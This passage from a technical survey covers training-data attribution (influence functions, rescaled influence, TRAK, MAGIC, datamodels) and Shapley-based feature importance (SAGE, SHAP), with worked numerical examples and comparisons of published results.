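| B | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 5 | −2 | 4 |

The average Hessian is 2.5, so removing D should change θ by (−2/2.5)/4 = −0.2, to 1.8. The test case is a new customer with an income of 1 who spends 4. The model predicts 2, the loss is 2, and its gradient is −2, so the estimated change in the loss is −2 × −0.2 = +0.4. Actual retraining on A, B and C gives θ = 1.67 and raises the loss by 0.72. The estimate has the correct sign, which means D is helpful, but it is only slightly more than half the actual increase. The formula keeps the curvature fixed, although removing D also removes 4 of the 10 units of total curvature.

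With thousands of customers, one sample affects the curvature much less. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, and their influence estimates closely matched leave-one-out retraining for the 500 most influential images.

Koh and Liang also used influence functions to find the source of an error. They trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. They deliberately deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, leaving four, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The model's coefficients did not reveal the cause, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one marking a patient as a child. For one misclassified child, however, the four children in the training set were 30 to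 40 times as influential as any other patient. Koh and Liang also extended the derivation to small changes in a sample's features, which allows parts of a training image to be scored.

The main computational obstacle is the Hessian, which has a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters. Koh and Liang avoid building it by using an iterative method to compute the product of H⁻¹ and the test gradient for each test case. They then multiply the result by each training sample's gradient. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, a review by Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), describes a later shortcut called EK-FAC, which approximates the curvature of each layer with two much smaller matrices.

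### Rescaled influence functions and groups of samples

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects for the curvature lost when a sample is removed. For linear and logistic regression, the method divides the sample's estimated effect on the parameters by 1 − h, where h is the sample's leverage. In the example, a customer's leverage is its share of the total curvature. D's leverage is 4/10, so its estimated effect on θ becomes −0.2/0.6 = −0.33, exactly the result of retraining. The estimated change in the test loss rises from 0.4 to 0.67, still below the actual 0.72 because the test loss is itself curved.

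The four leverages are 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, and their sum equals the number of parameters, 1. This equality holds for any ordinary linear regression, so the average leverage is the number of parameters divided by the number of samples. The correction is therefore negligible for a small model trained on many samples, and large when there are almost as many parameters as samples.

Analysts often want to know the effect of removing a whole group of samples, such as all the records from one hospital. Both methods estimate it by adding up the estimated effects of removing each member. For customers B and D together, the ordinary estimate of the change in θ is −0.3 and the rescaled estimate is −0.44, while retraining gives −0.6. Recalculating the curvature without the group would give the exact answer here, but it must be redone for every group. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that the rescaled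 sum comes close to this fuller correction when different samples move the parameters in nearly unrelated directions, as they tend to in models with many parameters. A model with one parameter is the worst case, because every sample moves it along the same line.

Rubinstein and Hopkins removed 0.1% to 5% of the samples from five datasets of images, emails and sounds. The rescaled estimates were close to the results of retraining, whereas ordinary influence functions usually underestimated the effect. The same happened when they planted a picture of a car labelled "truck" in the training set and estimated how its removal would change the prediction for that picture. A filter based on ordinary influence could therefore overlook a poisoned sample. But all these models were logistic regressions, most of them trained on the outputs of a fixed neural network, so the results do not show that rescaling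 is enough when the whole network is trained.

### Why the approximation fails in deep networks

The derivation assumes that the loss is convex, with a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. A deep network's loss has many low points, and retraining without one sample may lead to a different low point. Where training stops, the loss may also curve downwards in some directions, and the formula then moves the parameters the wrong way. Zhu and Cangelosi describe the usual fix, which replaces the Hessian with a related matrix that has no downward curvature and adds a constant to the diagonal (damping). The calculation then works, but its result describes an altered loss.

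Developers also often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Suppose the shop fits its model by gradient descent, starting at θ = 0. Each step subtracts the slope of the summed loss, multiplied by a learning rate of 0.05, from θ. The shop stops after two steps, which take θ to 1 and then to 1.5. At θ = 1.5, D's gradient is −4 and the total curvature is 10, so the influence formula predicts that removing D would lower θ by 0.4. Repeating the two steps without D gives θ = 0.85, a drop of 0.65. The formula uses only the final model, so it leaves out D's contribution to the first step, when the model fitted D even worse.

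The third difficulty is randomness. Training starts from random parameters and processes the samples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Some of the difference between the original model and one retrained without a sample therefore comes from this randomness rather than from removing the sample.

Koh and Liang tested a neural network that was still improving after 500,000 steps. Predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86 for the 100 most influential samples. However, the network had only 2,616 parameters, and after removing each sample they continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps, which is an easier test than retraining from new random parameters.

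### Datamodels, TRAK and the retraining-correlation test

One response to these problems was to go back to retraining, on a very large scale. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures. For each test picture they fitted a linear formula, or datamodel, that predicts a classifier's output from which training pictures it received. Each training picture's coefficient is its score. The predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average outputs of classifiers trained on new random subsets. For half of the test pictures, removing fewer than 200 training pictures chosen using these scores was enough to make the classifier wrong.

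*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) turned the same idea into a test for any attribution method, the linear datamodeling score. The tester trains models on random subsets of the training data and records each model's output for one test case. The tester also predicts each output by adding up the attribution scores of the samples in that model's subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, averaged over test cases. A value of 1 means that the method puts the retrained models in the right order, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

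This measures only order, so a method can score perfectly and still get the size of every effect wrong. The table shows results for ordinary influence functions on the shop's fully trained model when two customers are removed at a time. The output is the predicted spending of a customer with an income of 1, which equals θ.

| Customers removed | Estimated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | +0.3 | +0.6 |
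| B and C | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |
| C and D | 0 | 0 |
| A and D | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| B and D | −0.3 | −0.6 |

The rank correlation is 1, even though every non-zero estimate is half the true change. Such scores are good enough for choosing which samples to inspect first, but would mislead someone who wanted to know how far a prediction would move.

TRAK pursues the same goal as datamodels with much less computation. It approximates a trained network with a simpler model that is linear in the network's gradients, compresses those gradients by random projection, and applies a known leave-one-out formula for logistic regression. It then averages the results over a few trained networks. On an image task and a language task, Park and colleagues found TRAK as accurate as datamodels and 100 to 1,000 times faster, while influence functions were much less accurate.

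### MAGIC: differentiating the whole training run

Datamodels and TRAK estimate how models trained in a certain way behave on average. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) removes the problem of randomness by estimating how one particular model would have behaved if only its training data had been different. Everything else, including the starting parameters and the order of the data, stays fixed. The output then depends only on the data, so in principle a method can predict it perfectly.

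MAGIC gives every sample a weight of 1 and calculates how the final output would respond to a small change in each weight, through every step of training. This is the exact influence function for the run, and it requires neither convexity nor a finished fit. The calculation, by an algorithm called REPLAY, goes backwards:

1. Find how sensitive the output is to the final parameters.
2. Go back to the last training step. For each sample used in it, calculate how much its weight affected the output through that step.
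3. Calculate how sensitive the output is to the parameters as they were before that step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 back to the start of training, and add up each sample's effects.

In the shop's two-step run, the output equals the final θ, so its sensitivity to θ is 1. In the second step, D's weight contributed 0.05 × 6 = 0.3. A small change in θ before that step would reach the output at half its size, because the step corrects part of it. In the first step, D contributed 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, of which 0.25 reached the output. MAGIC would therefore predict a drop of 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 if D were missing. The true drop is 0.65, and the ordinary formula predicted 0.4. MAGIC's remaining error comes from extending a straight line from a tiny change in D's weight to complete removal.

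Going backwards requires the parameters from every training step, which would take too much memory to store for a large model. REPLAY instead saves a small number of checkpoints and repeats the training steps between them whenever it needs an intermediate model. *GUILD*, a 2026 paper that uses MAGIC to guide the collection of demonstrations for imitation learning, explains this procedure.

Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the training data and compared MAGIC's predictions with the results of retraining. The correlation was 0.96 for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model that they fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the actual size of the losses. Part of its advantage probably comes from the test, which holds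 the training run fixed, whereas TRAK is designed to estimate an average over runs. MAGIC's accuracy fell as the share of data removed grew towards 20%, as expected of a linear approximation.

The main drawback is that each prediction needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Explaining one CIFAR-10 prediction took about 15 minutes on a single graphics processor. TRAK and EK-FAC needed much longer, but their computation hardly grows with the number of predictions. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of passes. One pass can measure the effects on a weighted combination of many predictions as easily as on one, so the paper's two methods use a few informative combinations to estimate the effects on each prediction. Both were more accurate than the available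 alternatives with the same number of passes.

MAGIC also needs training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights must not make the estimated effects jump. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that it is often enough to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then cannot attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

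### How errors grow over a training run

The high scores do not hold for every kind of training. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied MAGIC to small language models trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic in *MathaMAGICal*. In a run of 30,518 steps, the sensitivity that MAGIC carries backwards grew by at least 0.4% per step, which compounds to a factor of about 10^53 over the whole run. Almost 45% of the attribution scores became too large for the computer to represent. Limiting the growth produced finite scores, but their correlation with retraining was only 0.17 to 0.22, which is not distinguishable from chance with the 12 subsets tested.

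Attribution worked much better over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues started from four checkpoints of a larger model and attributed only the next 100 steps, and the typical correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99. The attribution scores measure the data's effect within those steps, not a sample's contribution to the model's training as a whole.

The rankings of individual blocks of text also did not carry over to other runs. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates), the rankings from different runs had correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Patterns across types of data, however, were stable. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts, for instance, were more than twice as common among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks as in the data overall. Types of data are therefore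 a better guide than the scores of single blocks for choosing the next model's training data.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, examined the errors of methods that need less computation and also follow a sample's effect through later training steps. The largest avoidable error arose because existing formulas assumed plain stochastic gradient descent, but developers train most modern models with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step size for each parameter. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared both versions' estimates with the actual effect of leaving one sample out of one training step. The table gives the rank correlations.

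| Model | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small image network | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Even with the right optimiser, the estimates are poor at high learning rates. Each step adds a small error from the straight-line approximation. A higher learning rate makes each error larger, and more errors accumulate when more of the run remains. Deng and colleagues did not analyse MAGIC, which follows the actual optimiser but uses the same kind of approximation.

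Developers can use this finding to choose training data, scoring candidate samples at each step by their expected effect a certain number of steps later. In a test on handwritten digits, looking five steps ahead worked best at a learning rate of 0.01, and 25 steps at 0.0001. Looking further ahead captures more of a sample's effect but makes the estimate less reliable.

### Predicting a distribution of outputs

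Fixing the random seed suits questions about an existing model, but a developer about to retrain may care more about the range of models that could result. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore predicts how removing a sample would change the distribution of outputs over training runs. The method is to train several models with different seeds, estimate how each model's output would shift without the sample, and compare the original outputs with the estimated ones. The comparison can use the average, the variance or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to match the other.

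These measures can identify different samples as the most influential. In a small regression problem, removing one sample shifted the average prediction more than removing any other. Removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run, so an analyst who looked only at averages would overlook the neighbour's influence.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also partly defend ordinary influence functions. They prove that, under certain assumptions and with long enough training, the effects found by following a training run settle into a distribution that influence functions approximate, even if the loss is not convex. This may explain why the formula is often useful in deep networks despite its unrealistic derivation, but it does not make the formula reliable for one particular run.

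### Auditing a model without access to its training setup

MAGIC needs the training code, the data in their original order and the means to repeat the run. An outside auditor of a commercial model sometimes has the data but rarely has the rest. To test what such an auditor can do, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute model on the same data, computed TRAK scores on it and checked the scores against retrained versions of the real model (*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*). The table shows the results when the real model was ResNet-9, an image classifier.

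| Substitute model | Size relative to the real model | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Same design and size | 1 | 0.32 |
| Same design, deeper | 2.3 | 0.28 |
| Very small ResNet | 0.015 | 0.21 |
| Simple convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.3 | 0.10 |
| Logistic regression | 0.001 | 0.05 |

A substitute model's similarity in design to the real model mattered more than its size. A substitute with 1.5% of the real model's parameters kept about two thirds of the accuracy, so such audits need little compute. ResNet-18 belongs to the same family as the real model but did worse than a simple convolutional network. This suggests that knowing the general type of architecture is not enough, contrary to what Zhang and colleagues conclude. Even a perfect guess of the architecture reached only 0.32, so an auditor should treat these scores as leads to investigate.

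Zhang and colleagues queried the real model and trained substitutes to imitate its outputs. The imitation succeeded, but the attribution scores hardly improved. The scores depend on gradients, which can differ greatly between two models that give similar answers.

An auditor can sometimes score training samples without training a model. For a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, scores computed on the public model before fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.18 with the results of retraining, slightly higher than the 0.16 for scores from the fine-tuned model. Selecting the top 60% of training samples by either set of scores led to similar results, and both were better than random selection.

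All these methods score training samples, so they require access to the training data. An auditor without it can only test whether a particular text or image was part of the training set, a separate task known as membership inference.

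## Valuing features: SAGE and two ways to remove a feature

An analyst can value a feature the same way as a sample, by retraining without it. Retraining a credit model without the income column shows how much the column adds to the rest of the data. The analyst can also keep the existing model and remove people's incomes from its input, which shows how much that model relies on them.

SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) hides features from an existing model to measure how much the model depends on each one across a whole dataset. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) proposed it in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*. Later work on valuing blocks treats it as vertical valuation.

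### How SAGE scores a feature

Let f be a trained model, X a person's features, Y the label and ℓ the loss. When the model has only the features in S, SAGE replaces its prediction with

$$f_S(x_S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S],$$

the average prediction over the values that the hidden features might take, given the known ones. The utility of S is the resulting fall in the average loss:

$$v_f(S)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(f_\varnothing,Y)]-\mathbb{E}[\ell(f_S(X_S),Y)].$$

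The first term is the loss from giving everybody the model's average prediction. A feature's SAGE value is its Shapley value under this utility, so the values of all the features sum to the model's total reduction in loss relative to that average prediction.

Covert and colleagues estimate the values by sampling:

1. Pick a random row of the dataset and a random order of the features.
2. Hide every feature, so that the prediction is the model's average, and compute the loss for this row.
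3. Reveal the next feature in the order. Fill in the features that are still hidden with values from other random rows, average the model's predictions over several such fillings, and compute the loss again.
4. Credit the newly revealed feature with the fall in the loss.
5. Continue until no feature is hidden, then start again with a new row and a new order. A feature's estimated value is its average credit.

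Suppose a credit model predicts 600 on average and the chosen person's true score is 700. Revealing the person's income moves the prediction to 660, and then revealing their age moves it to 680. The squared error falls from 10,000 to 1,600 and then to 400, so this pass credits income with 8,400 and age with 1,200. The variance of the estimates is inversely proportional to the number of passes, and none of the steps require training a model.

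Step 3 departs from the definition, which allows only values that are plausible given the known ones. It uses values from random rows, so the model may have to score a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Covert and colleagues used random rows in their experiments for practical reasons, but considered the implausible combinations undesirable.

They also tested whether the sum of the SAGE values for a subset of features predicts how well a new model performs with just those features. For each dataset, they trained models on 5,000 random subsets of the features (1,500 for the digit images) and correlated each model's performance with its subset's total SAGE value. They did the same with scores from simpler methods, including the permutation test, which shuffles one column and measures how much the existing model's loss rises, and one-feature models, which measure how well each feature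 predicts the label on its own.

| Dataset | Features | SAGE | Permutation test | One-feature models | Leave-one-out with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rental | 12 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Bank marketing | 16 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Credit quality | 20 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| Breast cancer genes | 50 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 | −0.04 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | −0.45 |

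Leave-one-out fails on the larger datasets, where removing a single gene or pixel barely affects a retrained model. SAGE does much better, but the permutation test matches it to two decimal places on all five datasets. The experiment is therefore good evidence against leave-one-out, but only weakly supports the view that Shapley averaging is worth the extra computation. Even the best methods reach only 0.49 on the digits, probably because neighbouring pixels share much of their information and no sum of separate scores can capture that.

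Hiding features from a fixed model is also useful for finding faults. Covert and colleagues altered one column of the bank's test data, for example by shifting every month by one or by recording call lengths in seconds instead of minutes. The model became less accurate, and the column's SAGE value changed enough to identify it as the cause. Retraining on altered data would have concealed the fault, since a shifted month carries the same information as the original.

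### SHAP explains one prediction

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is better known than SAGE and easily confused with it. It divides up a single prediction. As *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) defines it, the utility of a set of features is the model's average output when only those features of the person are known. The scores then satisfy

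$$f(x)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)]+\phi_1(x)+\dots+\phi_d(x).$$

For the person with a predicted credit score of 680, SHAP would split the 80-point difference between that prediction and the average of 600 among the features. It would not use the true score of 700. SAGE instead splits the reduction in error, averaged over everyone. Covert and colleagues show that applying SHAP to the loss for each row and averaging the results would give the SAGE values, but in their tests this took 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations as estimating them directly.

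Analysts often rank features across a dataset by their average absolute SHAP scores, but this ranking can be very different from SAGE's. Suppose the label equals x₁ and a model predicts x₁ + x₂, where x₂ is independent noise with the same distribution as x₁. Both features move the predictions by the same amount on average, so their average absolute SHAP scores are equal. If each feature has variance 1 and the loss is squared error, the SAGE values are 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, because x₂ moves the predictions away from the truth.

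### Retraining, conditional averaging and independent averaging

Covert and colleagues also define a utility that depends only on the data:

$$v(S)=\min_{\hat y}\mathbb{E}[\ell(\hat y,Y)]-\min_{g}\mathbb{E}[\ell(g(X_S),Y)].$$

Here g can be any model that uses only the features in S. An analyst can estimate v(S) by training a new model on those features. Covert and colleagues call this "universal predictive power", as opposed to the model-based predictive power that SAGE uses.

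An example with two identical features shows how much the choice matters. Let Y = x₁ = x₂, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the existing model output x₁. With no features, the prediction is 0 and the average squared error is 1. "Independent averaging" replaces a hidden feature with values from random rows, as in the sampling algorithm, while "conditional averaging" follows the definition.

| | Independent averaging | Conditional averaging | Retraining |
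|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of x₁ alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Utility of x₂ alone | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Utility of both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Value of x₁** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Value of x₂** | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The methods disagree only about the value of knowing x₂ alone. Independent averaging gives the model random values of x₁, so its predictions average out to 0 and x₂ adds nothing. Conditional averaging sets x₁ equal to the known x₂, so the model gets the right answer. A retrained model uses x₂ directly.

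Independent averaging can also separate models that behave identically on all real data. Besides x₁, two other formulas predict Y perfectly in this example:

| Model | Independent averaging: x₁, x₂ | Conditional averaging or retraining: x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 2x₁ − x₂ | 2, −1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

No accuracy test on real rows could distinguish these models. Independent averaging distinguishes them by testing them on rows where x₁ and x₂ differ, which never occur in the data. Those rows are irrelevant to someone who wants to know what the data contain, but they matter to someone who worries that the two columns will diverge next year, perhaps because one supplier changes how it records income.

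Conditional averaging and retraining agree here only because the model is perfect. Suppose instead that Y = x₁ + x₂, where the two features are independent with variance 1, and the model still outputs x₁. Retraining gives both features a value of 1, since each accounts for half of the label's variance. Both kinds of averaging give x₁ a value of 1 and x₂ a value of 0, because the model doesn't use x₂ and x₁ is independent of it. Conditional averaging can credit an unused feature only if it is correlated with a feature the model uses.

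Covert and colleagues prove that v and v_f are equal if the model makes the best possible predictions from the full set of features and the loss is a suitable one, such as squared error for regression. The proof relies on conditional averaging, so it does not apply when their sampling method fills in values from random rows.

Liu and colleagues write in *2D-Shapley* that the counterfactual in vertical valuation compares models trained with and without a column, and they cite the SAGE paper as the work that has studied vertically partitioned data. But SAGE trains one model on all the columns and never retrains it. The description in *2D-Shapley* fits the Shapley value of v, or an older method called Shapley net effects, which trains a linear model on every combination of features.

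The slip is harmless when a model is close to optimal and its features are nearly independent, but the duplicate columns show that it matters for payment. If different suppliers own x₁ and x₂, they receive equal payments under retraining, whereas under SAGE as Covert and colleagues ran it, the supplier whose column the model happens to use receives everything. That split may be appropriate for a supplier who threatens to leave after training, because the existing model would have to run without the column. For a supplier who might never have joined, retraining is the relevant comparison.

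### "True to the model" or "true to the data"

Researchers have debated the two kinds of averaging since about 2019, mostly in the context of SHAP. They usually call independent averaging "marginal" or "interventional", and conditional averaging "observational" or "conditional". Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither is better in general. Independent averaging is true to the model because a feature the model ignores always scores zero, while conditional averaging is true to the data because correlated features share credit.

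Their first example used health records from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. Independent averaging gave body mass index a score of zero. Conditional averaging gave it some importance, because it is correlated with features in the model, and lowered the scores of those features. An auditor might want conditional averaging because a lender may remove race from its model while keeping postcodes that partly reveal it, and independent averaging would then give race a score of zero.

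Chen and colleagues illustrated the case for independent averaging with a model of loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, set up to ten of them to their averages in that order, and measured the fall in the predicted log odds of default. Predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking from independent averaging. This was bound to happen because, in a linear model, a feature's Shapley value under independent averaging is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is how much the log odds change when the feature is set to its mean. The experiment confirms what the scores measure, but it does not show that applicants could make these changes or that the changes would help them repay.

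To make the case for conditional averaging, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso, a regression that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional averaging ranked more of the 40 true genes near the top because it gave credit to genes that the lasso had passed over. They note that another regression, the elastic net, spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. Choosing a different model can therefore provide some of the benefit of conditional averaging.

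*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) compares the two ways of removing a feature in a model that outputs 2x₁ + x₃. The features have variance 1, and x₂, which the model ignores, has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. The importance scores divide up the variance of the model's output, of which x₁ accounts for 4. x₂ alone explains 0.8² = 64% of that, or 2.56. Conditional averaging gives x₂ the average of 2.56 and 0, which is 1.28, and x₁ the average of 4 and 1.44, which is 2.72. Independent averaging gives x₂ a score of 0 and x₁ a score of 4.

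In this example, Gnasso's 95% confidence intervals for the conditional scores contained the true value only 77% of the time for x₁ and 70% for x₂. More data does not solve the problem when features are nearly identical, so Gnasso recommends giving a group of such features a single score. The conditional method is therefore least reliable for strongly correlated features, where the choice between the two methods matters most.

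There is still no agreed default for removing a feature. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes independent averaging as dominant in recent work and in the most common software. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), from the same month, describes conditional averaging as standard. Gnasso holds that the two methods estimate different quantities, which is close to the position Chen and colleagues took six years earlier.

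A third option is to use knowledge of why the features are correlated. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) shows the results for linear models with two features. If a common cause explains the correlation, the causal values match those from independent averaging. If each feature influences the other, they match the conditional values. An analyst can use this to justify choosing one method over the other, but only if they already know the causes.

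### Objections to Shapley feature importance

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, consider the choice between the two kinds of averaging a catch-22. Conditional averaging needs the distribution of the hidden features for every possible subset, which an analyst must model separately. It also makes the scores depend on which columns count as features. Suppose A and B each have a utility of 10 alone and 12 together, so each has a value of 6. Adding an exact copy of B, which contains no new information, lowers A's value to 4.67 and gives B and its copy 3.67 each, so the two B columns together gain the 1.33 that A loses. Retraining has the same weakness, but independent averaging avoids it if the model ignores the copy.

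Independent averaging can create impossible rows. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a table whose third column is the product of the first two. Filling in that column from another row almost always breaks the relationship, so the model has to make a prediction for a kind of input that was not in its training data. They cite work by Dylan Slack and colleagues, who exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated on real rows but behaved differently on the artificial rows that SHAP's software generates, so that the explanations looked fair.

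Chen and colleagues reply that these are reasons to choose the method to suit the purpose, and that each kind of averaging is meaningful when used for the right one. This answers the objection that the two versions contradict each other, but it does not help an auditor who needs independent averaging to learn what a model uses and who cannot trust the model's owner.

Other objections apply to both versions. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features whose averages are zero, so its output for a person with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 10 is 10. With either feature hidden, the average output is 0, so each gets a SHAP score of 5. Kumar and colleagues object that features of very different size receive equal credit. A defender could answer that an equal split is fair because neither feature changes the average output without the other. But the scores still omit the useful fact that raising x₁ by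 0.1 adds 1 to the output, while raising x₂ by 0.1 adds only 0.1.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, have an even simpler counterexample. Their model has two features, each 0 or 1, and produces these outputs:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, the value of x₁ alone guarantees an output of 1. If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. Knowing x₁ first raises this average by 0.25 to 1. Knowing x₂ first raises it to 1.25, and x₁ then lowers it by 0.25. The two contributions of x₁ cancel, so SHAP gives x₁ a score of 0. It gives 0.25 to x₂, which cannot change this prediction while x₁ stays at 1. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) had already proved that such reversals can occur even with exact Shapley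 values.

The arithmetic is correct, and the score of 0 means that, on average, learning x₁ does not move this prediction away from 0.75. But the score is a poor guide to which feature guarantees the output. In *The Explanation Game*, the critics Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) argue for keeping the Shapley value and changing the utility. For instance, if a set of features had a utility of 1 when it guaranteed the prediction and 0 otherwise, x₁ would score 1 and x₂ would score 0.

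The counterexample is also weaker against SAGE. If the label equals the model's output, the SAGE values over the four inputs are 0.19 for x₁ and 0.38 for x₂ under squared error. The contributions of x₁ no longer cancel because SAGE measures reductions in average error, and knowing x₁ reduces the error whichever feature comes first.

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) criticises SAGE directly. With conditional averaging, SAGE assigns importance to features that the model does not use, and when many features are correlated, most of them receive some importance. The list is then too long to explain much, so the paper examines modified versions of SAGE. Any stricter rule has a drawback, however. If every feature that the others can replace scores zero, both duplicates in the earlier example score zero, as they do under leave-one-out.

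Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, suggest settling such disputes by first stating what would make a feature unimportant. In the duplicate example with the model x₁, the feature x₂ is unimportant in that the model does not use it and retraining without it does not worsen predictions, but it is important in that it predicts the label. The feature x₁ is important in that the model uses it, but retraining without it does not worsen predictions either. A value of 0.5 for each feature therefore does not mean that removing either would worsen predictions after retraining. Someone who wants to shorten a questionnaire should test the shorter version directly. For similar reasons, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns against using Shapley scores automatically to select features.

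Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, question the axioms themselves. They consider three common requirements for explaining a single prediction: the scores sum to the difference between the prediction and a baseline output, a feature that never affects the output scores zero, and the scores for a sum of models add up. They prove that for smooth, nearly linear models, any reasonably stable method that meets these requirements gives almost the same scores as multiplying each feature's change from the baseline by the model's gradient. Their alternative keeps only the last requirement. It approximates a model by many small boxes, each with a constant output, assigns scores to each box by a chosen rule and adds them up. This allows a wider range of methods, but the analyst still has to judge what counts as importance to justify the rule for a single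 box.

People can also misread a correct score. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with one input whose output is 2 − (x − 1)². Someone with x = 1 gets a score of +2 and may conclude that a higher x would raise the output further, although x = 1 already gives the maximum. They also cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but relied on it when deciding whether a model was ready for use.

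### How far the analogy between features and samples goes

Despite their different purposes, methods for features and methods for samples have much in common. Zhang and colleagues, in their position paper on unified attribution, argue that both fields rely on perturbations, gradients and linear approximations, and that the same is true of methods that score a model's internal components. They list many methods by technique, including these:

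| Technique | Features of one input | Training samples |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one piece | Occlusion | Leave-one-out |
| Average over subsets | SHAP | Data Shapley |
| Fit a linear formula | LIME | Datamodels |
| Add up gradients along a path | Integrated Gradients | TracIn |

Occlusion covers part of an image with a grey square and records how the prediction changes. LIME switches features of one input on and off many times and fits a linear formula to the outputs, much as a datamodel does with training samples. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature as the input moves from a baseline to its actual value. TracIn compares the gradients of a training sample and a test case throughout training and adds up the results.

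Valuing features and valuing training samples are similar enough that algorithms can carry over from one to the other. For example, SAGE's sampling procedure uses random orders, as truncated Monte Carlo Shapley does. The methods also share weaknesses. Occlusion and leave-one-out, for instance, both tend to miss the combined effect of several features or samples.

But the paired methods differ in more than whether they remove rows or columns of the table. Zhang and colleagues mention that feature attribution leaves the model's parameters unchanged, whereas removing a training sample means retraining. This difference matters for the duplicate columns. If we occlude each column in turn by setting it to its average of 0, the loss of the model x₁ rises by 1 for x₁ and by 0 for x₂. If we instead apply leave-one-out to the columns, retraining without each in turn, the loss rises by 0 both times,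 as it does for two duplicate samples.

SHAP and Data Shapley differ even more. SHAP divides one prediction among the entries of a single row and keeps the model fixed, while Data Shapley usually divides test performance among all the training rows and retrains the model for every subset. SAGE is closer to Data Shapley because it also divides performance, but the true counterpart is the Shapley value computed by retraining the model on different sets of columns.

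Retraining also affects the linear formulas. LIME approximates a fixed function, which for most models always returns the same output for a given input. A datamodel has to average over the randomness of training, and each of its trials takes a training run instead of a single prediction. Among the gradient methods, Integrated Gradients follows a path from a baseline input that the analyst chooses, while TracIn follows the path that training took.

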